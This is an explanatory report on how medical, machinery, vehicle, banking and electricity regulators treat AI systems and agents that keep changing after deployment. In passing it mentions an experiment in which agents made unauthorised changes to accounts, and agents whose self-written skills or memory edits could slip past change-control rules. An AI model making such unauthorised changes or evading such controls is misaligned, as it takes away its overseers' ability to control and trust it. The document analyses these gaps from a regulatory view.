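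Suppose a sepsis alarm goes off when a patient's risk score passes 0.4, and the maker wants each hospital's copy to adjust that threshold between 0.3 and 0.5. The maker can test the alarm across the whole range before sale. An agent that writes its own skills is much harder to fit into a plan, because nobody can list the skills in advance. The plan would have to authorise the procedure the agent uses to accept or reject skills. The insulin pump trial tested a procedure for making changes, but each pump could change only its dosing.

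The number of versions is a practical obstacle too. If each of 200 hospitals had its own copy of a device, and each copy changed once a month, there would be 2,400 versions a year. Clinicians checking 50 cases for each version would review 120,000 cases a year, so most of the checking would have to be automatic. The accuracy printed on the device's label also might not describe any hospital's copy.

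### The FDA's discussion paper of August 2026

On 18 August 2026 the FDA published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI, such as language models. Its web page states that the paper is neither draft nor final guidance and isn't intended to change policy. The page also leaves open whether the FDA has the legal power to do what the paper discusses.

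The paper sorts functions on two axes. One runs from giving information, through directing someone to act, to acting under a clinician's supervision and finally acting alone. The other is how much harm a wrong output could do. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) reports several of the agency's examples:

| | Less harm if wrong | More harm if wrong |
|---|---|---|
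| The device advises | Cream for a poison ivy rash | Whether chest pain needs emergency care |
| The device acts alone | Prescribing antibiotics for confirmed strep throat | Starting clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke |

The maker would first benchmark the finished product, rather than the language model inside it, on up to ten kinds of ability. These include recognising an emergency, expressing uncertainty, calculating doses and stopping for human approval before an irreversible action. Excess caution would also count as a failure, because sending every patient to the emergency department does harm. The maker would then confirm the product's performance clinically, with methods ranging from tests on old records or in shadow mode to a prospective study, depending on the risk.

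A language model could grade the answers if it were independent of both the device maker and the developer of the underlying model, as a human expert must be. That condition is sensible but may not be enough, because judges from other developers in Zhou's experiment still made some of the same errors as the original judge.

After sale, the maker might repeat the benchmarks, have independent clinicians review a sample of real outputs, and watch for falling performance. The FDA asks whether AI agents could do some of this work. According to Katten's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach*, the monitoring issues include continuous learning in devices already in use. The agency also asks which changes a maker could handle without a new application, and what should happen when a supplier updates the language model inside another company's device, which may change the device without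 any action by its maker.

Innolitics describes one way to limit the problem. In UpDoc, which the FDA cleared in December 2025, a language model talks to the patient and a fixed protocol makes the decisions. This design would let a company improve the conversation without changing the medical rules, but if the model misunderstood a patient's answer, the protocol could still receive the wrong facts.

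### Less evidence before sale, more after it?

The paper's most consequential question is whether the FDA should accept "greater premarket uncertainty" in return for closer monitoring after sale, as MedTech Dive reports. The agency received more than 500 comments on the paper, and much of the advice conflicted, according to RAPS's *GenAI*.

Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies get AI devices cleared, strongly favours the exchange. It argues that a study before sale tests one version of the device on one group of patients, months before launch, and can bankrupt a small company. It adds that monitoring after sale continues as the device and its patients change, and can find failures that nobody predicted.

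Suppose a device holds 100,000 conversations a month and gives dangerous advice in 1 of every 2,000. A test of 1,000 conversations before sale has a 61% chance of missing the fault, which supports the consultancy's argument. But if clinicians review 1% of conversations after sale, they will find one dangerous answer every two months on average. By then about 100 patients will have received such advice. Reviewing every conversation with a model judge would find the fault sooner, provided the judge can detect the mistake.

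Monitoring can therefore replace some evidence about rare faults, but it is a poor substitute for evidence that the device works at all. It also requires someone to withdraw the device quickly when a fault appears.

Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, doubts that the FDA would make the exchange in practice. Earlier guidance already allowed evidence collected after sale to fill some gaps, but in Lenz's experience the agency has been reluctant to use that option. Lenz adds that quality rules require new checks after a design change, whereas a generative device may drift without any distinct change. Lenz also says the FDA may need new legal powers to require monitoring. A lawyer quoted by MedTech Dive expects the FDA to rely heavily on companies to report how their devices evolve.

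Not all of industry wants more monitoring either. AdvaMed, a trade group for device makers, opposed universal monitoring rules in response to an earlier FDA request and called duplicative requirements a risk to safety and innovation, MedTech Dive reports. It did support monitoring in proportion to risk, and it wasn't commenting on the 2026 paper. If the FDA accepted weaker studies before sale and also left monitoring largely to companies' existing procedures, patients would lose a protection with no clear replacement.

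Other comments concern the framework itself. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) wants objective criteria for placing a device on each axis, because two companies could otherwise classify similar products differently. It objects to the word "competency", which may suggest a general ability that the tests haven't shown. It also opposes treating a device as riskier just because patients use it. The FDA wants extra care with such devices because patients are less able to recognise a mistake, according to Applied Clinical Trials' *FDA Seeks Public Input on Regulatory Framework for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). A rule could satisfy both sides if it based risk on whether a qualified person will check the output before the patient acts on it.

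Provider groups want makers to answer for the safety and performance of their tools, since makers are best placed to evaluate them (Vaidya, 2026, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*). This is straightforward for an update that the maker releases, but harder if a device has learned to make errors from one hospital's records, because the maker may never have seen the records or the version that caused the harm.

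The answers may take a long time. Covington notes that the agency published its first discussion paper on adaptive AI devices in 2019 and the main guidance years later. The new paper doesn't specify how much evidence each part of the risk grid would require.

### Medical devices in Europe

In the European Union, the Medical Device Regulation requires an independent organisation, called a notified body, to assess most software that informs diagnosis or treatment. The maker must tell that body about substantial changes and may need its approval before releasing them. The regulation has no formal equivalent of the US plan, but the European Commission proposed adding one in December 2025.

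The EU's AI Act does address learning after sale. It treats AI in a medical device as high-risk if the device needs a notified body's assessment. Normally, a substantial modification to a high-risk system requires a new assessment. For a system that continues to learn, changes don't count as substantial modifications if the provider determined them in advance and included them in the technical documentation for the first assessment. The US plan uses the same basic idea, but the Act gives much less detail on how to test each change.

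The Act also requires providers to deal with feedback loops, in which a system's biased outputs influence the data it later learns from. That would apply to the medical model that learns from patients whose treatment changed because of its warnings.

These rules don't yet govern devices. The Act was originally due to apply to AI in regulated products from 2 August 2027, but EU negotiators agreed in May 2026 to move the date to 2 August 2028. The Commission's December 2025 proposal would go further and exempt medical devices from most of the Act's direct requirements, leaving device law to cover the same risks. For now, a company that wants to sell a continuously learning device in Europe has to persuade a notified body under rules that lawmakers wrote mainly for products that change in distinct steps.

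### Machines with "self-evolving behaviour"

The EU's Machinery Regulation uses almost the same term as AI researchers. From 20 January 2027, it will require a notified body to assess safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning to perform a safety function. If such a system is built into a machine, the notified body has to assess only that system. Manufacturers can't certify these parts themselves, although they can certify many other machines. The notified body can examine a representative model, check an individual machine or assess the manufacturer's whole quality system.

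This requirement depends on whether the part that learns keeps people safe. Suppose a factory robot learns better ways to pick up boxes, while a conventional laser scanner stops the arm whenever someone comes near. The learning software doesn't trigger the requirement because it doesn't perform the safety function. If the robot instead relies on a camera system that learns to recognise people, that system does trigger it.

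The regulation doesn't define "self-evolving", so it's unclear whether the term covers a network that is trained to recognise people before sale and never changes afterwards. It wouldn't qualify under the definition AI researchers use, because it doesn't keep changes from its own experience. A cautious manufacturer would ask for the assessment anyway, since a mistake by an unchanging network can also injure someone.

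The manufacturer must also set the limits of the safety functions in its risk assessment. Neither the machine nor its operator may change settings or rules in a way that could create a hazard, even while the machine is learning. A robot could learn to move faster within a fixed speed limit, but not to exceed that limit. A fixed limit is easier to verify than a promise that everything the robot learns will be safe. Limits work less well for hazards that nobody can express as a simple limit, such as handing someone a knife blade-first.

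ISO 10218:2025, the international standard for industrial robots, has one part on the robot and another on the complete installation. It covers topics including emergency stops, the reliability of safety functions, robots that share a space with people, and cybersecurity. It has no dedicated procedure for approving a controller that keeps learning. It also excludes consumer and medical robots, so a manufacturer couldn't rely on it alone for a robot that folds laundry in people's homes.

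### Software updates in automated vehicles

Developers of automated vehicles often use a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the vehicle is acceptably safe for stated roads and conditions. UL 4600, a US standard for safety cases, requires the developer to keep the argument up to date. When the software changes, the developer works out which claims depend on the changed part and renews the evidence for them.

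For example, an update to the screen that greets passengers shouldn't affect the evidence on braking. But retraining the network that detects pedestrians could affect almost every claim about driving in a city, including claims about situations where the old network worked well. Renewing only part of the evidence therefore saves the least work for the changes a learning system makes most often.

In countries that apply United Nations Regulation 156, including EU members, a vehicle manufacturer needs an approved process for managing software updates. It must determine whether an update affects anything covered by the vehicle's approval and, if so, return to the authority before releasing it. US federal law requires no such approval before sale, and manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet the safety standards. Under either system, a fleet that learns centrally and receives tested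 releases is much easier to assess than one in which every car rewrites its own driving software.

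## What do financial and electricity rules require of a model that changes?

Financial and electricity rules mostly leave companies to test and approve their own model changes. The main exception is that European banks need a supervisor's permission to make large changes to the models they use to calculate their capital requirements. The rules are written for models that change only when a person decides to change them.

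### Model risk management in American banks

Banks use statistical models to decide who gets a loan and to estimate how much a portfolio could lose. For 15 years the main US guidance on controlling these models was SR 11-7, which the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the supervisor of national banks, issued in April 2011. The agencies told banks to review each model at least once a year and to validate material changes. They also recommended running the old and adjusted versions side by side and comparing both with actual outcomes. If the adjusted version did no better, the bank was to rethink the change before adopting it.

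SR 11-7 no longer applies. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) replaced it on 17 April 2026, and the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation issued the same text. For a model that predicts whether borrowers will default, the main steps are:

- Inventory. The bank lists the model, with enough information for others to understand its risks.
- Validation. Before first use, people with enough expertise and independence examine the model's design, data and test results. They also need enough standing in the bank to get it changed. In an urgent case the bank may start using the model earlier, with limits on its use or closer monitoring.
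- Outcomes analysis. The bank compares predictions with results. If the model predicted that 2% of a group would default and 4% did, the bank may have to recalibrate or rebuild it.
- Ongoing monitoring. The bank checks whether new products, customers or market conditions have made the model less accurate.

The new guidance does not require an annual review. When a bank should validate a model depends on several factors, including how often and how much the model changes. This flexibility suits a model that changes often, but the bank has to decide for itself which changes need a new validation.

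Outcomes analysis is particularly hard for a model that changes. If a bank retrains its model for predicting loan defaults every month and waits a year to see who defaults, the results describe a version that is 12 updates old. The bank also never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. A model retrained on the loans it approved therefore has the same gap in its data as a cancer detector that gets biopsy results only for the patients it flagged.

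The guidance isn't enforceable, and the agencies say they won't criticise a bank merely for not following it. They can still act if poor model management leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. They expect the guidance to matter most to banks with over $30 billion in assets.

It also excludes generative and agentic AI, which it calls "novel and rapidly evolving", but covers other kinds of AI. It therefore applies to a conventional credit-scoring model that retrains itself every night, but not to a language-model agent that writes credit memos, even if that agent never changes. Most self-evolving agents are built on language models, so the systems that change least predictably fall outside the main guidance on model risk.

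### What do examiners look for in a bank's AI agents?

The agencies planned to ask the public about banks' use of AI, including AI agents, according to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026). They don't appear to have issued that request by early December. The OCC also withdrew its 1997 guide to examining credit scoring models.

On 4 November 2026 the OCC gave its examiners a framework for generative and agentic AI, which it calls "Super Intelligence" after a recent executive order. The OCC (2026) suggests classifying a system mainly by what could happen if it fails and how much authority it has. A simple rule-based agent that can start payments may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents.

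According to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a bank may reassess a system after a material change and adapt its validation to how fast the system changes. The framework specifically mentions continuously updated models. It suggests monitoring rare, harmful events as well as average performance. In Li and Zhu's experiment, monitoring only average performance would have missed the extra unauthorised changes to accounts.

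The framework sets no requirements for banks and covers only those the OCC supervises. State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks. *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reports that the agencies' umbrella group published its own questions, document lists and risk tiers for AI examinations in September. No US bank supervisor appears to have issued a binding rule specifically for self-evolving systems.

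### Model rules in the United Kingdom and the euro area

The Bank of England's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) published its model risk principles, SS1/23, in 2023, and they took effect in May 2024. They apply to banks with permission to use internal models to calculate capital. Like the US guidance, they cover model inventories, independent validation and monitoring. The PRA also expects each bank to make a named senior manager responsible for the whole framework.

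SS1/23 defines a model more broadly than the US guidance, under which a model produces "quantitative estimates". Under SS1/23 the output can also be qualitative, so a language model that recommends for or against a loan could count as a model in the UK but not in the US. SS1/23 sets out what the supervisor expects and is not itself a rule, but unlike the US guidance, it doesn't include a promise that ignoring it will bring no criticism.

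The European Central Bank (ECB), which supervises the euro area's largest banks, added a section on machine learning to its guide to internal models in July 2025. The guide covers models that determine a bank's capital. The ECB expects a bank to understand a machine-learning model's results and to justify the model's complexity. The guide explains how the ECB applies EU law and doesn't add legal requirements.

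EU law requires a bank to get its supervisor's permission before it makes a material change to a credit-risk rating system that it uses to calculate capital. The 2014 regulation on such changes, as first adopted, treated a change as material if, for example, it reduced the risk-weighted assets covered by the system by at least 15%. Supervisors calculate a bank's minimum capital from its risk-weighted assets. For many smaller changes, the bank only has to notify its supervisor.

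Suppose a rating system updates itself every month and each update reduces that figure by 2%. No single update comes near 15%, but ten together reduce it by 18%. The regulation forbids a bank from splitting one material change into smaller ones, but it's unclear whether small monthly updates count as splitting. This is a financial version of the bio-creep that can affect medical devices. A supervisor could prevent it by comparing each update with the last version it approved rather than last month's.

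### The Basel traffic-light test

Banks that use internal models for trading risk also face a numerical test of whether their estimates of possible losses are large enough. The Basel Committee, an international group of bank supervisors, introduced the test in 1996. The committee's standards become binding when countries adopt them.

Each day the bank estimates a loss that it should exceed on only 1% of trading days, called its 99% value at risk. If the estimate is 10 million euros and the bank loses 12 million, that day is an exception. Over 250 trading days, or about a year, an accurate model should produce an average of 250 × 0.01 = 2.5 exceptions. If days are independent, the chance of exactly *k* exceptions is

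P(*k*) = C(250, *k*) × 0.01ᵏ × 0.99²⁵⁰⁻ᵏ

where C(250, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* days out of 250. The table compares an accurate model with one whose estimates are too low, so that losses exceed them on 2% of days.

| Zone | Exceptions in 250 days | Chance if the true rate is 1% | Chance if the true rate is 2% | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 0–4 | 89.2% | 43.9% | No extra capital |
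| Yellow | 5–9 | 10.8% | 53.1% | Capital multiplier rises with each exception |
| Red | 10 or more | 0.03% | 3.0% | Highest multiplier; supervisors presume the model is faulty |

Under the Committee's current standard, the multiplier rises from 1.5 in the green zone to 2 in the red zone. The test rarely puts an accurate model in the red zone, but a model with twice the proper rate of exceptions has a 44% chance of being placed in the green zone. Large losses tend to cluster in crises, so 250 days contain less information than the formula assumes.

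The formula also assumes that the chance of an exception is the same every day, which may not hold for a model that changed during the year. If an accurate version runs for 200 days and then an update runs for 50 days with exceptions on 4% of them, the expected total is 2 + 2 = 4. The bank then has a 63% chance of staying in the green zone, even though its current model produces exceptions four times as often as it should.

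Looking at each version separately doesn't help much, because a version that lasts a month has only about 21 trading days of results. If losses exceed its estimates on 5% of days, it still has a 34% chance of getting through the month without an exception. Rerunning the latest version on the past 250 days provides more data, but the result will probably look too good if that version learned from those days.

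When a model keeps changing, a year of daily estimates is better evidence about the bank's whole process for producing and updating them than about the current version. The same was true of the insulin pump trial, but the trial had 219 separate update histories and the bank has only one. A green result is also weak evidence about next year's estimates if the bank has since changed how the model updates itself.

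### Trading algorithms in the European Union

EU law has specific rules on changing a trading algorithm. Under Delegated Regulation 2017/589, an investment firm must do the following:

1. Test a new algorithm, or a substantial update to one, in an environment separate from live trading. The tests must show that it doesn't behave in unintended ways or contribute to disorderly markets.
2. Have a person designated by senior management authorise the release.
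3. Release it within preset limits, for example on the number of instruments it trades and the value of its orders.
4. Monitor it in real time, with alerts within five seconds of a problem, and be able to cancel all its outstanding orders at once.
5. Validate its trading systems every year. The stress test includes twice the highest volume of messages from the previous six months.

For each material change, the firm must also record what changed, when, who made the change and who approved it. With a self-evolving agent, there may be no person who made the change in the ordinary sense. The firm could name the agent's version and the person responsible for it, but that person may not know why the agent changed.

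How often the agent needs approval depends on what counts as a substantial update. If every rule it learns overnight counts, someone has to authorise a release each morning, but if none does, the agent could replace its whole strategy in a few months without further approval. One workable arrangement would be for a separate copy of the agent to do the learning, with the firm releasing a tested version at intervals.

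These duties protect the market more than the firm's investors. An algorithm can pass every test on its orders and still lose money because its developers overfitted the backtest.

### A proposal for Agent Reliability Profiles

Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026) write in *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* that no published standard sets out how a bank should state what an AI agent may do and show that it stays within those limits. They propose a document for each agent, called a Profile. Hsu is a former acting head of the OCC, and the work is sponsored by MLCommons, a non-profit. The paper, dated September 2026, is a working draft for comment, and no bank has to follow it.

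A Profile describes one deployed system, including its model version, surrounding software, tools and access rights. The same model with different access rights would need another Profile. The table summarises one of the paper's examples, an agent that reviews alerts about possible money laundering.

| Part of the Profile | Example |
|---|---|
| Autonomy | The agent works through an alert, and an analyst approves the outcome |
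| Domain | Retail banking alerts about two suspicious patterns of payments |
| Actions | It may read, analyse, draft and recommend, but not close a case, freeze an account or contact a customer |
| Controls | Read-only access to customer data and a record of the evidence |
| Performance floors | No invented facts in its reports and no attempts at forbidden actions, among others |
| Validity window | One month |
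| Invalidation rules | A material change to the model, tools, patterns covered or controls ends the claim early |

The first four rows form the operating boundary, and the bank claims that the agent is reliable only inside it. A failed floor blocks the Profile even if the agent's average performance is high, so better results on ordinary alerts can't make up for invented evidence.

The evidence has three possible levels. At Level 1, the bank compiles its own documents and settings without running any tests. At Level 2, it tests the agent in its own environment, and at Level 3, an independent assessor runs the tests. The overall level is the lowest level reached for any part of the boundary, so strong evidence about access rights can't make up for weak evidence about autonomy.

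Hsu and colleagues also want evidence that people actually review what they approve. If analysts accept nearly every recommendation within seconds, the Profile has to describe the agent as more autonomous than its settings suggest. The bank could test this by occasionally inserting a wrong but harmless recommendation and counting how often analysts catch it.

The floors are hard to verify. By the rule of three, an agent that produces 300 reports without an invented fact could still invent one in up to 1% of reports. Hsu and colleagues call for repeated runs, with more where mistakes would be more serious, but don't say how many are enough. They also acknowledge that banks and vendors have an incentive to classify their own agents favourably.

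The invalidation rules are the main difficulty for a self-evolving agent. A change to the model or its surrounding software that can alter tested behaviour would normally invalidate the claim, so if the agent writes itself a new skill every night, its Profile may last only a day. Hsu and colleagues leave open which changes need a full new evaluation and which need only a limited retest.

Their proposal for agent-building platforms may be more practical. A bank would show that the platform's software prevents any agent from exceeding a fixed level of autonomy or reaching data outside its permitted context, rather than testing every agent in full. These limits resemble a fixed speed limit on a robot that is still learning. An agent could still change within them, but the platform's Profile wouldn't show whether the agent worked well. A fault in the platform would also invalidate the Profiles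 of all the agents that depend on it.

Singapore's financial regulator has worked on enforcing such limits as an agent acts. Hsu and colleagues describe its July 2026 reference model, in which software checks the agent's identity, authority and risk limits before each action. The software would then block a forbidden payment at the last step, even if the agent attempted it because of a learned skill that nobody had reviewed.

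### Electricity: old duties, few rules about AI

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes mandatory standards for the high-voltage grid, and in the United States the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves them. No NERC standard appears to address self-evolving AI specifically. FERC explains that the cybersecurity standards, known as Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP), specify the results companies must achieve but let them choose the technology. A commentary on Energy Central observes that nearly all the CIP standards predate generative AI and contain no provisions for or against it.

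Existing duties still apply when a grid operator uses AI. NERC requires certified people in real-time control-room positions, and transmission operators must ensure that the grid's condition is assessed at least every 30 minutes. If an operator opens a line on an AI system's advice and this overloads another line, the company is still responsible for the violation.

Change-control rules are harder to apply. Under CIP-010-4, the version before FERC's 2026 revisions, a company must keep a baseline for its more critical systems that lists the operating system, installed software, open network ports and security patches. It must authorise and document any change from that baseline. An agent that installed new code would clearly trigger this duty, but it might not if it only added a sentence to its own memory, even though that sentence could change which power line it recommends switching.

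These standards also deal mainly with security. They can stop an unauthorised person from changing an agent, but an authorised change can still make the agent's advice worse. A utility would have to detect that with its own tests, such as recalculating the power flow for a fixed set of past situations.

NERC is reviewing the standards for gaps related to AI and other technologies (Buchanan, *Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP) Roadmap*, 2026), and it released a CIP Roadmap in January 2026 (Georgoulis, *CIP Roadmap*). In March, FERC approved 11 modified standards for systems that share physical computers (*Order No. 919; Virtualization Reliability Standards*, 2026). NERC is also exploring a more flexible "100-series" of standards for cloud and third-party systems (Morgan Lewis, *Rethinking CIP Compliance for Cloud and Emerging Technologies*, 2026). That could matter for agents because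 many of the strongest language models run in their developers' cloud, where the developers can update them.

Official descriptions of AI in real-time operation mostly present it as an aid to people. ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), from the Texas grid operator, describes systems that give operators information and recommendations to help them decide faster. A working group of CIGRE, an international association of grid engineers, studied AI in network operation from 2022 to 2024 and thought it might reduce operators' mental load and the volume of data they face. *CISA's AI Guidance to Power Plants* (Wills) summarises for power companies the US cybersecurity agency's principles for AI in systems that control physical equipment. All three documents offer information or advice and create no new duties.

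In the European Union, a 2017 regulation on operating transmission systems requires grid operators to follow the N-1 rule and train and certify their control-room staff. A 2024 regulation adds cybersecurity duties for cross-border electricity flows. Neither regulation sets out how to test a controller that rewrites its own rules. An operator that wanted to use one would have to show that the grid stayed within its limits, but would have little guidance on how much evidence to collect after each change.

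### The AI Act on credit and electricity

The EU's AI Act also covers some credit and electricity systems, but its duties for these uses don't apply yet. The Act treats AI as high-risk if it evaluates an individual's creditworthiness, unless it is used to detect fraud, or if it serves as a safety component in the supply of electricity. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but an amending regulation took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. It postponed the duties for both uses to 2 December 2027, a date that the Slovenian regulator AKOS confirms for the whole list of high-risk uses in *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*.

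The Act's categories cover only part of each sector. Credit memos about companies, like those in FinEvo-Bench, fall outside the credit category because it covers only individuals. An assistant for grid studies, such as PFAgent, probably isn't a safety component, because engineers use it for planning and not to protect the running grid. Software that disconnects equipment to prevent an overload would be much more likely to qualify.

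As with medical devices, changes the provider specified in advance don't count as substantial modifications. But providers of credit-scoring or electricity systems generally assess their own compliance, without a notified body. A bank that built its own adaptive scoring model could therefore both define the permitted changes and judge whether the model complied, although the authorities could check its work later.

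The Act generally covers a high-risk system already in use before the start date only if its design changes significantly afterwards, and it gives no numerical threshold for a significant change. Suppose a bank starts using a self-evolving credit agent in November 2027, and by 2029 the agent has rewritten most of its skills. The bank could argue that the design is still the same because it always included learning, while a regulator could reply that the agent now makes decisions differently.
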